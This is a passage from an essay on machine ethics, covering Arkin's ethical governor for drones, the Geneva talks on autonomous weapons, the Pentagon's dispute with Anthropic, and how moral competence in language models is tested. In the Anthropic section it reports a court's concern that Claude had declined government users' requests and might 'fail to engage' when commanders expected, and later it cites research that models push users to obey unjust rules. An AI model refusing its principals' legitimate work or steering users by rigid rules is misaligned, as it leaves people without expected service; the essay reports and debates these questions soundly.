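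A robot would not panic or want revenge. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed its target, whereas a soldier who waited might die. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources.

With US Army funding, he and his colleagues designed a program they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The program sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It made four checks before a simulated drone could fire.

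1. It checked how certain the drone's sensors were that the target was, for example, an enemy soldier. This certainty, λ, had to reach a threshold, τ, that people had set before the mission.
2. It went through a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, such as the rule against attacking hospitals. If any of them applied, the drone could not fire.
3. It looked for an order that required the attack. Without one, the drone could not fire.
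4. It searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings, and compared that harm with the most that the target's military importance could justify.

The drone could therefore fire only if

λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applied, some order required the attack, and *D* ≤ *L*(*m*)

where *D* is the least harm the governor could find, *m* is the target's importance on a scale from 1 to 5, and *L*(*m*) is the harm allowed at that level. In the prototype, a target of importance 1 justified no harm to civilians or buildings, and a target of importance 5 justified a high level of it.

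In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor calculated where to release a 500-pound bomb so that it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

Arkin does not claim that the program is ready for use. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use it. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to translate the laws of war into a form a machine can use and how to tell combatants from civilians.

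Many war crimes have causes other than a soldier's fear. Arkin's own list includes unclear orders and pressure from above for a high body count. The governor might prevent crimes committed in anger, but it offers much less protection against crimes of policy. A commander who wanted more bodies could make the robot kill more people by lowering τ or raising *m*, without deleting the laws of war from the governor's memory, which would take special permission from two people.

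### What the governor would have to know

Arkin's team assumed that other engineers would eventually work out how to identify targets. Sharkey objects that this leaves out the hardest part. The governor cannot itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier, because it relies entirely on information from other systems. In 2012 he thought a robot's sensors might show that something was human but could not show much more.

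Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, which weakens this objection. But Sharkey also argues that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to work out what people intend, and sharper images do not show that. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of telling a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter.

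Even a very accurate system could make many mistakes where fighters are rare. In an invented example, a town has 2,000 people, 100 of them fighters, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. It will correctly label 95 people as fighters but also mislabel 95 of the 1,900 civilians, so half of the people it labels as fighters will be civilians. If the governor treats "95 per cent accurate" as 95 per cent certainty about each person, its threshold will not protect those civilians. Calculating λ properly requires knowing roughly how many fighters are in the town, which an army is often still trying to find out.

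Proportionality causes a similar difficulty. The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey calls choosing the least harmful weapon the easy problem, and the US military already had software for it. He imagines an attack near a school with 200 children, in which such software reduces deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. The governor can solve only the easy problem, because somebody has to supply *m* and decide how many deaths each level of importance justifies.

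Sharkey thinks Arkin's vocabulary hides these limits. Arkin's design includes a variable called guilt, which rises when people report that the robot has broken a rule. When the variable passes a set level, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat switching off the heating, and suggests that nobody would be tempted to credit the robot with a conscience if Arkin had named the variable "weapons disabler".

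### Responsibility and respect

When a robot kills civilians by mistake, it is hard to hold anyone responsible, as with other automated decisions, and anyone accused could claim that someone had tampered with the robot. Sharkey considers it immoral to use a weapon without a clear chain of accountability. He quotes the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who counter that criminal trials are only one way to make armies obey the law, and that insisting on trials could block machines that would save civilians.

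Arkin agrees with Sharkey that a human must always bear responsibility, and the governor's design requires someone to accept it before the mission. That makes it easier to identify the person to blame, but the blame is still unfair if the commander could not have foreseen what the robot would do. A court may well acquit such a commander, leaving the victims' families without a conviction even though someone had accepted responsibility.

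Suppose robots killed 80 civilians where soldiers would have killed 100. Arkin thinks such a result might make it a moral duty to use the robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, objects that this argument relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist view of ethics, which judges actions by their results. The 80 may include people whom soldiers would have spared, and they might not accept that a lower total justifies their deaths.

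Susienka's argument that a person should bear the moral weight of a grave decision seems to apply here too. But it would also count against artillery, because a crew that fires at a point on a map has not considered its victims as individuals either. The argument is stronger against a robot that replaces a soldier who would have seen the person he was about to shoot than against one that replaces an artillery shell.

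Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could tell targets apart much more easily if militaries confined them to narrow settings, such as hunting submarines, where they are unlikely to encounter civilians. Arkin also wants robots to work only in narrowly defined situations, alongside soldiers, so he and Sparrow disagree more about using autonomous weapons in towns than about using them against submarines.

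### The talks in Geneva

Sharkey called his article *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* because he thought people could still avoid autonomous weapons, though he was not confident that they would. He asked what would stop a state from copying an enemy that had gained a strong advantage from them, and he feared that military necessity would prevail unless governments agreed on an explicit ban. Arkin called the use of such weapons inevitable, "perhaps unless outlawed by international law", and doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. He supported a moratorium and said he would not oppose a ban if the international community wanted one. When he called their use inevitable, he was therefore predicting what governments would do. Governments have been discussing the matter for 13 years.

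Article 36 of the 1977 protocol already requires many states to check whether each new weapon is lawful. But these reviews are internal and depend on good faith, as a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross explains, and nobody can oblige a state to publish the results. Sharkey adds that a robot is not a weapon until somebody arms it, which may be a simple last step, and by then the army has paid for everything else.

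Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single member can block a new rule. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

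The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. This is progress because the states have now agreed to write something. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The countries that refused binding rules this year can also refuse them again in 2028.

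Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country at war evidently does not have to oppose limits on autonomous weapons, perhaps because it must expect its enemy to use them too.

No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but the resolutions are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the results of two related Assembly votes from the previous year. A resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged further discussions, passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against.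 Support was lower for a second resolution, which demanded that nuclear-armed states ensure human control over the systems that command their nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 to 9, and Britain and France joined the opponents.

### What armies are doing

The United States revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human now initiates each action, but in future AI may initiate actions while a human monitors them. That would move the armed forces from the second row of the table above to the third. The doctrine also warns that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's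 AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

In a June memorandum, President Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*) and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command.

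It is much harder to establish how often autonomous weapons have attacked people. Khaama Press cites concerns about weapons with autonomous features in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But these features may only help a drone fly or follow a target that its pilot has chosen, and Anews notes that it is often unclear from public information how much humans were involved in an attack. A drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved the strike. Manufacturers and governments also have reasons to mislead. A manufacturer may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to sell it, and a government accused of killing civilians may prefer to say that a person was in control.

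### A developer that refused

Weizenbaum hoped that engineers would decline to build some systems. The AI company Anthropic made a similar refusal in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted permission to use its model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the company argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Unlike Sharkey's objection about accountability, this one would no longer apply if the models became reliable.

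When negotiations failed, Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one case, finding that the government had not justified its restrictions under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage its systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in another, voting two to one to uphold a designation under a different, broader law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

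The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for concern. Claude had already declined some government users' requests, and Anthropic could enforce its contract through how it trained the model. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when commanders expected it to. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions.

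The refusal kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, and neither ruling obliges Anthropic to change its terms. But the Pentagon could still buy another company's model or build its own. The Pentagon said in June that its AI was not selecting or striking targets by itself, so the refusal seems to have removed an option rather than stopped a weapon already in use. The designation also gives the next company more to lose by refusing. As with the two lenders, a developer that holds out alone bears the whole loss, while a rival can take the contract.

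The dispute also raises a problem for Arkin's proposal. His governor would refuse some attacks that a soldier had ordered, and he lists among the objections to his work that the military may not want robots that can refuse orders. But officers would set the governor's rules, whereas a company had set Claude's. After the ruling, a senior Pentagon official welcomed the assurance that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". An army may accept a machine that refuses to fire if the army decides when it refuses, but then the machine provides little protection against that army's own policies.

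### Lasers and landmines

Arkin compares a ban on autonomous weapons to attempts to ban artillery or aerial bombing, and notes that the Pope banned the crossbow in 1139. Sharkey instead cites landmines and cluster bombs. Each has chosen cases that suit his argument, so asking why some bans worked is more useful.

In 1995 the CCW states agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, before armies had made much use of them. The ban covered lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not those that measure distances or guide bombs. Armies gave up little because the ban was narrow and they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. The prospect of thousands of young veterans blinded for life also horrified people, and doctors could recognise the injury.

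Landmines were already in wide use, and some major powers wanted to keep them. Coalitions of campaign groups and willing governments therefore worked outside the CCW, so that nobody could veto a treaty. Sharkey counts 133 states that signed the resulting treaty in 1997 and 107 that adopted a similar one on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not sign either, but Sharkey wrote in 2012 that there had been little substantial use of these weapons since.

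That is no longer true. Russia has used both in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Like the shoguns' restrictions on guns, the ban lasted in those countries until a powerful neighbour seemed too dangerous, though it had kept their armies from using landmines for years.

Autonomous weapons meet few of the conditions that helped the laser ban. Armies expect a large advantage from them because software reacts faster than a person, and jamming a drone's radio does not stop it if it needs no pilot. Inspectors would also struggle to check a ban. A landmine is evidence that somebody laid it, but a software update could allow a drone that needed a pilot's approval to attack by itself. Public revulsion is the most promising condition, since people in Bigman and Gray's experiments objected to machines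 making military decisions as well as medical ones, but it may be harder to arouse because a victim's wounds look the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

A narrow ban would be easier to agree on than a general one. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Navies could keep the automatic guns on their ships, so armed forces would give up much less than under a complete ban. To make cheating harder, a treaty could require armed forces to record who approved each strike on a person and to show those records to investigators after a disputed attack. They could falsify the records, but many people would have to stay silent about it.

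A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the model of the landmine treaty if the talks fail again in 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, so it would not stop the armies most likely to build these weapons. But if the hundred or so countries that wanted binding rules this year all joined, manufacturers would lose those countries as customers.

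## If machines work where lives are at stake, must they reason about ethics?

Arkin designed his governor because he expected armies to use robots near civilians. Many defenders of machine ethics argue similarly that machines will work in hospitals, on roads and in homes, where people can get hurt, so they will have to reason about right and wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the premise, since robots are entering hospitals, but deny that the conclusion follows. Their critique appeared online in 2018, and defenders of the field have answered it at length.

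### Being present and being in charge

Researchers disagree about which machines need to reason about ethics. The robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz wrote that any ordinary decision can become morally charged if whatever the machine does might harm somebody. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this would include far too many machines. Industrial robots have injured and killed workers, and even an internet-connected kettle can do harm if someone steals the data it collects, so engineers would have to make both capable of ethical reasoning. Byford replies in Poulsen and colleagues that this is less absurd than it sounds, because household devices usually connect to a central hub that could do the reasoning for all of them. But the fact that engineers could do this doesn't show that a kettle needs ethical reasoning.

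Van Wynsberghe and Robbins then distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is around frail people it could hurt. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, the program that listens to emergency calls, is their example of a machine in the same position. A caller's life may depend on the conversation, but the operator decides what to do and bears the responsibility.

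They use Corti to present machine ethicists with a dilemma, and argue that nobody has shown that machines will inevitably need moral reasoning. If the claim is that machines in hospitals and armies will inevitably be given moral roles, Corti is a counterexample, because it does valuable work without one and the emergency service doesn't have to give it the operator's role. If the claim is only that machines will be present in such places, without moral roles, it is true but hardly new, since hospitals have had microwaves and coffee machines for years.

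But the Corti example refutes only a sweeping version of the claim. It shows that one machine can work without a moral role, while the inevitability argument requires only that people leave some ethically significant decisions to machines. An emergency service could keep its operators while a car company removed the driver. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that they are asking machine ethicists to show that delegation must happen, not trying to prove that it never will. An organisation that benefits from a machine without delegating anything to it is evidence that delegation is avoidable.

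*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen trial of how well this division of labour works. A program listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. When the program suspected an arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the program had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of those with an alert and 90.5 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

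The dispatchers often disregarded the program, so they were clearly still in charge. They had some reason to disregard it, since about four in five alerts were false. Unlike the doctors who accepted ChatGPT's planted errors, they showed little sign of automation bias. But the program detected 85.0 per cent of all the arrests in the calls it processed, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5 per cent, and dispatchers missed 22 arrests even after seeing a correct alert.

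Those 22 patients give the service a reason to let the program send ambulances itself. It would have the operator's role, but it might still not need to reason about ethics. Rosas argues in Poulsen and colleagues that once Corti could judge the facts as reliably as a person, it could send ambulances under a few fixed rules, much as a cash machine pays out money. A machine can therefore make a life-and-death decision without any moral reasoning. The dilemma obscures this possibility by equating a moral role with a need for moral reasoning.

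The fixed rules would still have moral content. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including those the trial had hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest. An ambulance on a wasted journey may reach somebody else too late. Whoever sets the program's alert threshold therefore decides how many wasted journeys a recognised arrest is worth, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

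### Guards, sensors and closed roads

Scheutz also claimed that the only way to minimise harm is to build morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always had other ways to deal with dangerous machines. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, and a lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people. Where a machine remains dangerous, people restrict where they use it, as they do by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if the aim is to prevent injuries, manufacturers should call their products safe robots. Calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them, which may increase sales but deceives buyers.

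They give a similar answer to the argument that unpredictable machines need moral competence. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could not predict its next move. This unpredictability endangered nobody, because the program could only play Go.

Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher washes plates inside a box, where it cannot hit anyone. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to look out for people in the kitchen. For driverless cars, the box would be roads with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Danielson's lift shaft also keeps people out of the way.

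Formosa and Ryan, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Macquarie University in Australia, give the fullest reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They defend artificial moral agents for some purposes, an unusual position even among specialists. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing such agents. Two were clearly opposed and seven were neutral.

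Formosa and Ryan object that closed roads would confine driverless cars to a few places and leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. They add that emergencies would still happen on the closed roads, for instance if one car broke down in front of another or an animal got through the fence. The first objection is strong if driverless cars are safer, which someone would have to establish for the particular car and road. They are also right that fences cannot prevent every emergency, but it does not follow that a car needs ethics to deal with the rest, since braking as hard as possible may be the best response to nearly all of them.

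### The machine ethicists reply

Poulsen and colleagues all think that research on artificial moral agents is worthwhile, but they answer the critique on different grounds.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote that anyone who agrees with machine ethicists should accept that a machine will inevitably take over the operator's role. The Andersons reply that this misdescribes their position, because they never claimed people must delegate every decision. They also deny that ethics is only about preventing harm. A robot looking after a small boy might rightly push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a car.

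This reply answers the accusation, but it also narrows their position. If people may keep some decisions for themselves, the need for ethical machines depends on which decisions they hand over. The Andersons' example doesn't require much reasoning from the robot, because its designers could decide in advance that it may risk a bruise to prevent a death.

Fossa claims that automating a whole task also hands its moral side to the machine. He says Corti is no counterexample, because the program does only part of the operator's job and would have a moral role if the service automated all of it. Designers could make a machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but it would no longer work on its own, and few people would want it. That leaves three options for driverless cars: forbid them, build them without moral sensitivity, or build them with some, which Fossa prefers.

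Fossa assumes that the machine will do the task roughly as a person did, but engineers can sometimes redesign the task, as they did with lifts. His argument is therefore strongest where nobody has found a way to remove the difficult choices, as in the care of someone who is seriously ill.

Byford thinks people are too slow to make some decisions. He says a driverless car may be safer if it never hands control back to its passengers, because they may not stay alert. He adds that a machine with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its programmers did not foresee.

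Speed is a good reason to let a machine act, but a weaker one for making it reason about ethics. The makers of a self-driving car have years to decide whether it should brake in its lane or swerve onto the pavement. Formosa and Ryan reply that a human driver in an emergency acts on instinct, whereas a computer has time to weigh moral considerations. That is true, but if the computer only applies priorities its makers chose, they did the moral thinking before the car was sold. The computer would need to reason about ethics itself only if the emergency raised a question they had not considered.

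Poulsen, whose argument relies on the shortage of carers, wants only some machines to make ethical decisions. He thinks a surgical robot should simply be safe, because a patient could be hurt if it started to make ethical decisions during an operation. But good care depends on the individual, so he wants care robots to adapt to what each patient values. He even accepts the comparison with the therapy dog, saying that patients would have a better experience if a dog could understand their values and act on them.

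Poulsen's example is a self-driving wheelchair with sensors that make it stop before it hits anything. An impatient user who values independence can take over the controls, but if the user is about to run into someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again. Safety always takes priority over the user's preferences in this design, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins might have little reason to object to it.

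A shortage of carers may show that hospitals need robots, or that governments should pay carers more, but it does not by itself show that care robots must reason about ethics. An engineer could program the wheelchair with a fixed rule that gives the user control whenever the path is clear. Poulsen's argument is stronger when patients' wishes differ in ways nobody can list beforehand. One woman may want the robot to keep her company and another may want it to leave her alone, and either may change her mind during the afternoon. Even then, a robot could follow their wishes without knowing why they matter.

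### Three cases where safety may not be enough

Formosa and Ryan agree with the critics that a toaster only needs to be safe. They think a machine may need ethical judgment in three kinds of case, provided leaving it to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

One is harm through inaction. Safety as engineers usually understand it keeps a robot from pushing you into a river, but doesn't make it try to save you if you fall in. A rescue robot could follow a simple instruction to pull out anyone in the water, but difficulties begin when the rescue requires someone to give something up. Allen and colleagues ask whether a good robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delays its owner's work, and whether the owner should be able to decide this in the settings.

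Another is a conflict between one person's safety and another's. A car may be unable to avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, and a robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it. A more capable machine will face such conflicts less often. The computer ethicist Keith Miller and his colleagues made this point about one of Winfield's experiments, in which a simulated robot tried to stop other figures from falling into a hole and could not save them all. They argued that it would help to make the robot more capable, but not to make it more ethical. Formosa and Ryan accept that capability matters, but point out that sometimes no available robot could save everyone.

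In the remaining case, a person's safety conflicts with her autonomy, her right to make her own choices. Formosa and Ryan describe a robot that ensures that a patient always takes her medicine, even when she has decided not to. Fossa gives a starker example in Poulsen and colleagues. A physically weak but clear-minded patient decides to stop eating and let herself die, but her robot carer goes on feeding her without injuring her. If safety means only physical safety, nothing has gone wrong, but the robot is overriding one of the most important decisions of her life.

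This is the best objection to the claim that "moral" just means "safe". It doesn't prove that the robot must reason about autonomy, because its makers could forbid it to feed anyone who refuses. But they would have to decide what it should do if a patient with dementia refused food because she thought it was poisoned. A robot that obeyed every refusal would let her starve, and one that ignored refusals would force-feed the woman in Fossa's example. Somebody has to judge whether each patient understands her choice, but that could be a doctor who visits once a day.

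Better design can settle some of these conflicts without any ethical reasoning by the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner, but whose car will not start if the driver has been drinking. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a machine ought to prevent. Formosa and Ryan reply that the simple device already produces the worst outcome for her, since it cannot consider her reasons. But drunk drivers could lie to a car that did consider reasons. An emergency button that started the car and alerted the police would help her, and most other drunk drivers would have a good reason not to press it.

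### One bed and two patients

An invented example shows more precisely where the two sides disagree. An intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. A woman of 35, who arrived first, has an 80 per cent chance of survival with the bed and 60 per cent without it. A man of 75 has a 50 per cent chance with the bed and 10 per cent without it. If they survive, she can expect to live another 45 years and he another ten.

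| Rule | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|
| First to arrive | The woman |
| Better chance of survival with the bed | The woman |
| Worse chance of survival without the bed | The man |
| More expected survivors | The man |
| More expected years of life | The woman |

Suppose two patients need the same bed. It would raise her chance of survival from 60% to 80%, and his from 10% to 50%. If they survive, she will live 45 more years and he will live ten. The expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if she gets the bed and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 if he does. But the bed would add an average of nine years to her life and only four to his. A rule that maximizes survivors therefore gives him the bed, while a rule that maximizes years of life gives it to her, even though everyone accepts the same medical facts.

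Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could treat the software as they treat Corti. It would show a doctor the four chances of survival, and she would choose. Reiter and colleagues describe AI triage systems roughly like this, which help nurses judge how serious each patient's condition is. The software would then need to be accurate but would not need to reason about fairness. Its designers would still have to be careful about how it presented the patients. If it listed them in order of expected survivors, a tired doctor might give the bed to whoever came first.

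Formosa and Ryan are right that no safety feature can provide a second bed when there is only one. Somebody has to decide whose life, or which kind of benefit, matters more in this situation. Yet the example meets only part of their test, because there is usually time to ask a doctor. The case for letting a machine decide would be stronger after an earthquake, with hundreds of patients and only three doctors. The Andersons want humans involved where people disagree about the ethics, which also counts against delegation here. People often disagree about cases in which one person's safety conflicts with another's, so the Andersons' advice would rule out some of the machines that Formosa and Ryan want.

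Suppose the hospital delegates the decision anyway and tells its programmers to maximise the expected number of survivors. The program gives the bed to the man because 1.1 expected survivors is more than 0.9. That comparison is only arithmetic. The hospital made the moral choice, to count survivors rather than years of life, before either patient arrived. Even a simple program that gives beds to whoever arrives first favours some patients over others, even if its programmer never thought about ethics.

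Whether this makes the program a moral reasoner depends on whether it uses a moral principle itself. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it cannot avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness and maximising happiness is right. They count it as a very simple explicit ethical agent. Another car could count pedestrians and swerve in the same way with no mention of happiness in its program. On Rosas's account, it would be an implicit agent, because only the programmers would have used the principle.

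For this reason, it makes more sense to say that the hospital decided the moral question and the program applied the answer, so the hospital should have to defend its rule publicly. But nobody at the hospital decided about this particular woman, so refusing her a bed was still an automated decision. She might want someone to consider facts that the rule leaves out, such as that the hospital had caused her illness by giving her the wrong drug, or that the man had signed a document refusing intensive care.

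A machine that could recognise the importance of such facts without specific instructions would come closer to moral reasoning. It might conclude that the man's refusal settles the matter, and that the hospital's mistake could give the woman a special claim. But the hospital would be harder to hold responsible for the result, because its managers would not have known how the machine would weigh a mistake they had never imagined. They would be responsible for trusting the machine, but they would not have made the decision themselves. A more flexible machine may therefore treat an unusual patient better than a fixed rule would, but it takes over more of the moral decision, which a fixed rule leaves with people.

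### Machines that meet moral questions without a moral role

When van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote, it was natural to assume that somebody would assign each machine its task. General-purpose language models have made this assumption much less safe. A company may offer a chatbot to help people write letters, and a user may ask it whether to stop her father's treatment. Nobody has given the chatbot a moral role, but it has to respond somehow, and even refusing to discuss the matter may affect what she does.

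Neely anticipated this problem in Poulsen and colleagues, arguing that a machine built for general use would end up in a wide range of situations, some morally significant, and that nobody could restrict it as they had restricted AlphaGo. The second half of the critics' dilemma is therefore harder to defend than it was. A chatbot that discusses a father's treatment with his daughter is not much like a coffee machine, even if she makes the decision. Still, the decision is hers, and the company could have the program give medical facts and refer her to a doctor.

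The case for moral reasoning is stronger when models act for people. The philosopher Seth Lazar once thought that machine ethics as a technical field was mostly a waste of time, because machines could not perceive what mattered morally. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he now argues that AI agents need what he calls normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. A general-purpose agent will face too many situations for anyone to list the right action in each. If people had to review everything it did, they would lose most of the benefit of having it. Lazar thinks filters that block harmful actions from outside the model face the same difficulty, because they also need to judge which actions are harmful.

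Lazar acknowledges that people could restrict what agents can do or where they can work, but he thinks this would give up a great deal of value and get harder as agents improve. His argument therefore shows that moral competence is necessary if people want highly general agents, but not that a hospital needs such an agent to allocate beds. The hospital could use a narrow program or ask a doctor.

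#### How researchers test for moral competence

Lazar thinks the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human does. He invites readers to ask one about a personal dilemma, and expects most to get a more sensible answer than most people would give. But the models were trained on what people have already written about similar dilemmas, so a sensible answer is weak evidence of competence.

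In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who copies the right answers performs well in an exam but can't be expected to do as well when the questions change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the similar worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments.

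The philosopher Joshua May, one of the roadmap's authors, explained the proposed tests to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). Researchers should write questions that are new to the models, then vary both the details that matter and the details that do not. Lying to your husband is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning his surprise party, while it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added but not when the day changes. May and his coauthors also cite research in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a short reply instead of offering multiple choices.

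Other researchers had already found fault with the usual tests. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complain that most studies give models tidy scenarios in which the morally important facts already stand out, and then check only the verdict. Studies also rarely test whether a model notices that it needs more information. Kilov and colleagues propose to assess five abilities:

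- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each one is
- explaining what reasons it gives for or against an action
- combining these reasons into a coherent judgment
- recognising what information is missing

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, make a similar complaint about the focus on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases.

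In the bed example, the hospital would learn very little from testing only the model's verdict, because reasonable people disagree about who should get the bed. It would learn more by hiding the man's refusal of intensive care in 20 pages of medical notes. A model that recommended giving him the bed without mentioning the refusal would fail the first test on the list, however well it explained its choice.

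Two recent papers reach different conclusions about the moral competence of language models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models could pick out morally relevant features when researchers added irrelevant material. The additions changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on the content of the lists, and the paper is optimistic about the models' competence. This is good evidence that irrelevant details did not easily distract the models, but weaker evidence that they noticed everything important, since a model that overlooks the same fact every time is also consistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, published two months later, argues that agents based on language models still lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, meaning reliable agreement between what they do and what people want them to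 do.

The disagreement is partly about what "competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. A hospital may not need a program to have those qualities, but it does need to know that the program responds to the right facts. May does not believe that current systems have even this kind of competence, though he thinks future ones might.

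A model can also understand reasons without acting on them. Lazar calls understanding reasons an analytical ability and acting on them a practical one, and says his group has mostly studied the analytical ability. He notes that people who want to behave better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. His group has also found that models that have learned to follow rules too readily push their users to obey rules, even unjust or absurd ones. Such a model might tell a nurse to follow the hospital's bed policy when the people who wrote it would have wanted her to make an exception.

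A hospital that wanted the flexibility of a language model would therefore have to give up the consistency of even a crude fixed rule, which gives the same answer however a doctor words the question. If the model chose the woman when the doctor asked for a paragraph and the man when the doctor asked for a single word, then who got the bed would depend on how busy the doctor was. The hospital could check for this fault by submitting old cases in several wordings before using the model for real patients.

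## Should machine ethics research and its deployment go ahead?

People who argue about machine ethics often don't distinguish between studying moral reasoning in machines, building prototypes, and deploying finished systems. A hospital that tests a language model on old cases is doing research. If it then lets the model allocate beds, it has deployed the model, and a patient may die because of how it allocates them. Hardly any of the people in the dispute object to studying moral reasoning in machines. They disagree mainly about whether companies should sell the resulting systems and whether anyone should use them.

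### What a moratorium would stop

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end their critique by proposing a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can keep studying the subject while the public is protected from the products. They also say that machine ethicists now bear the burden of proof and should give better reasons for building such machines.

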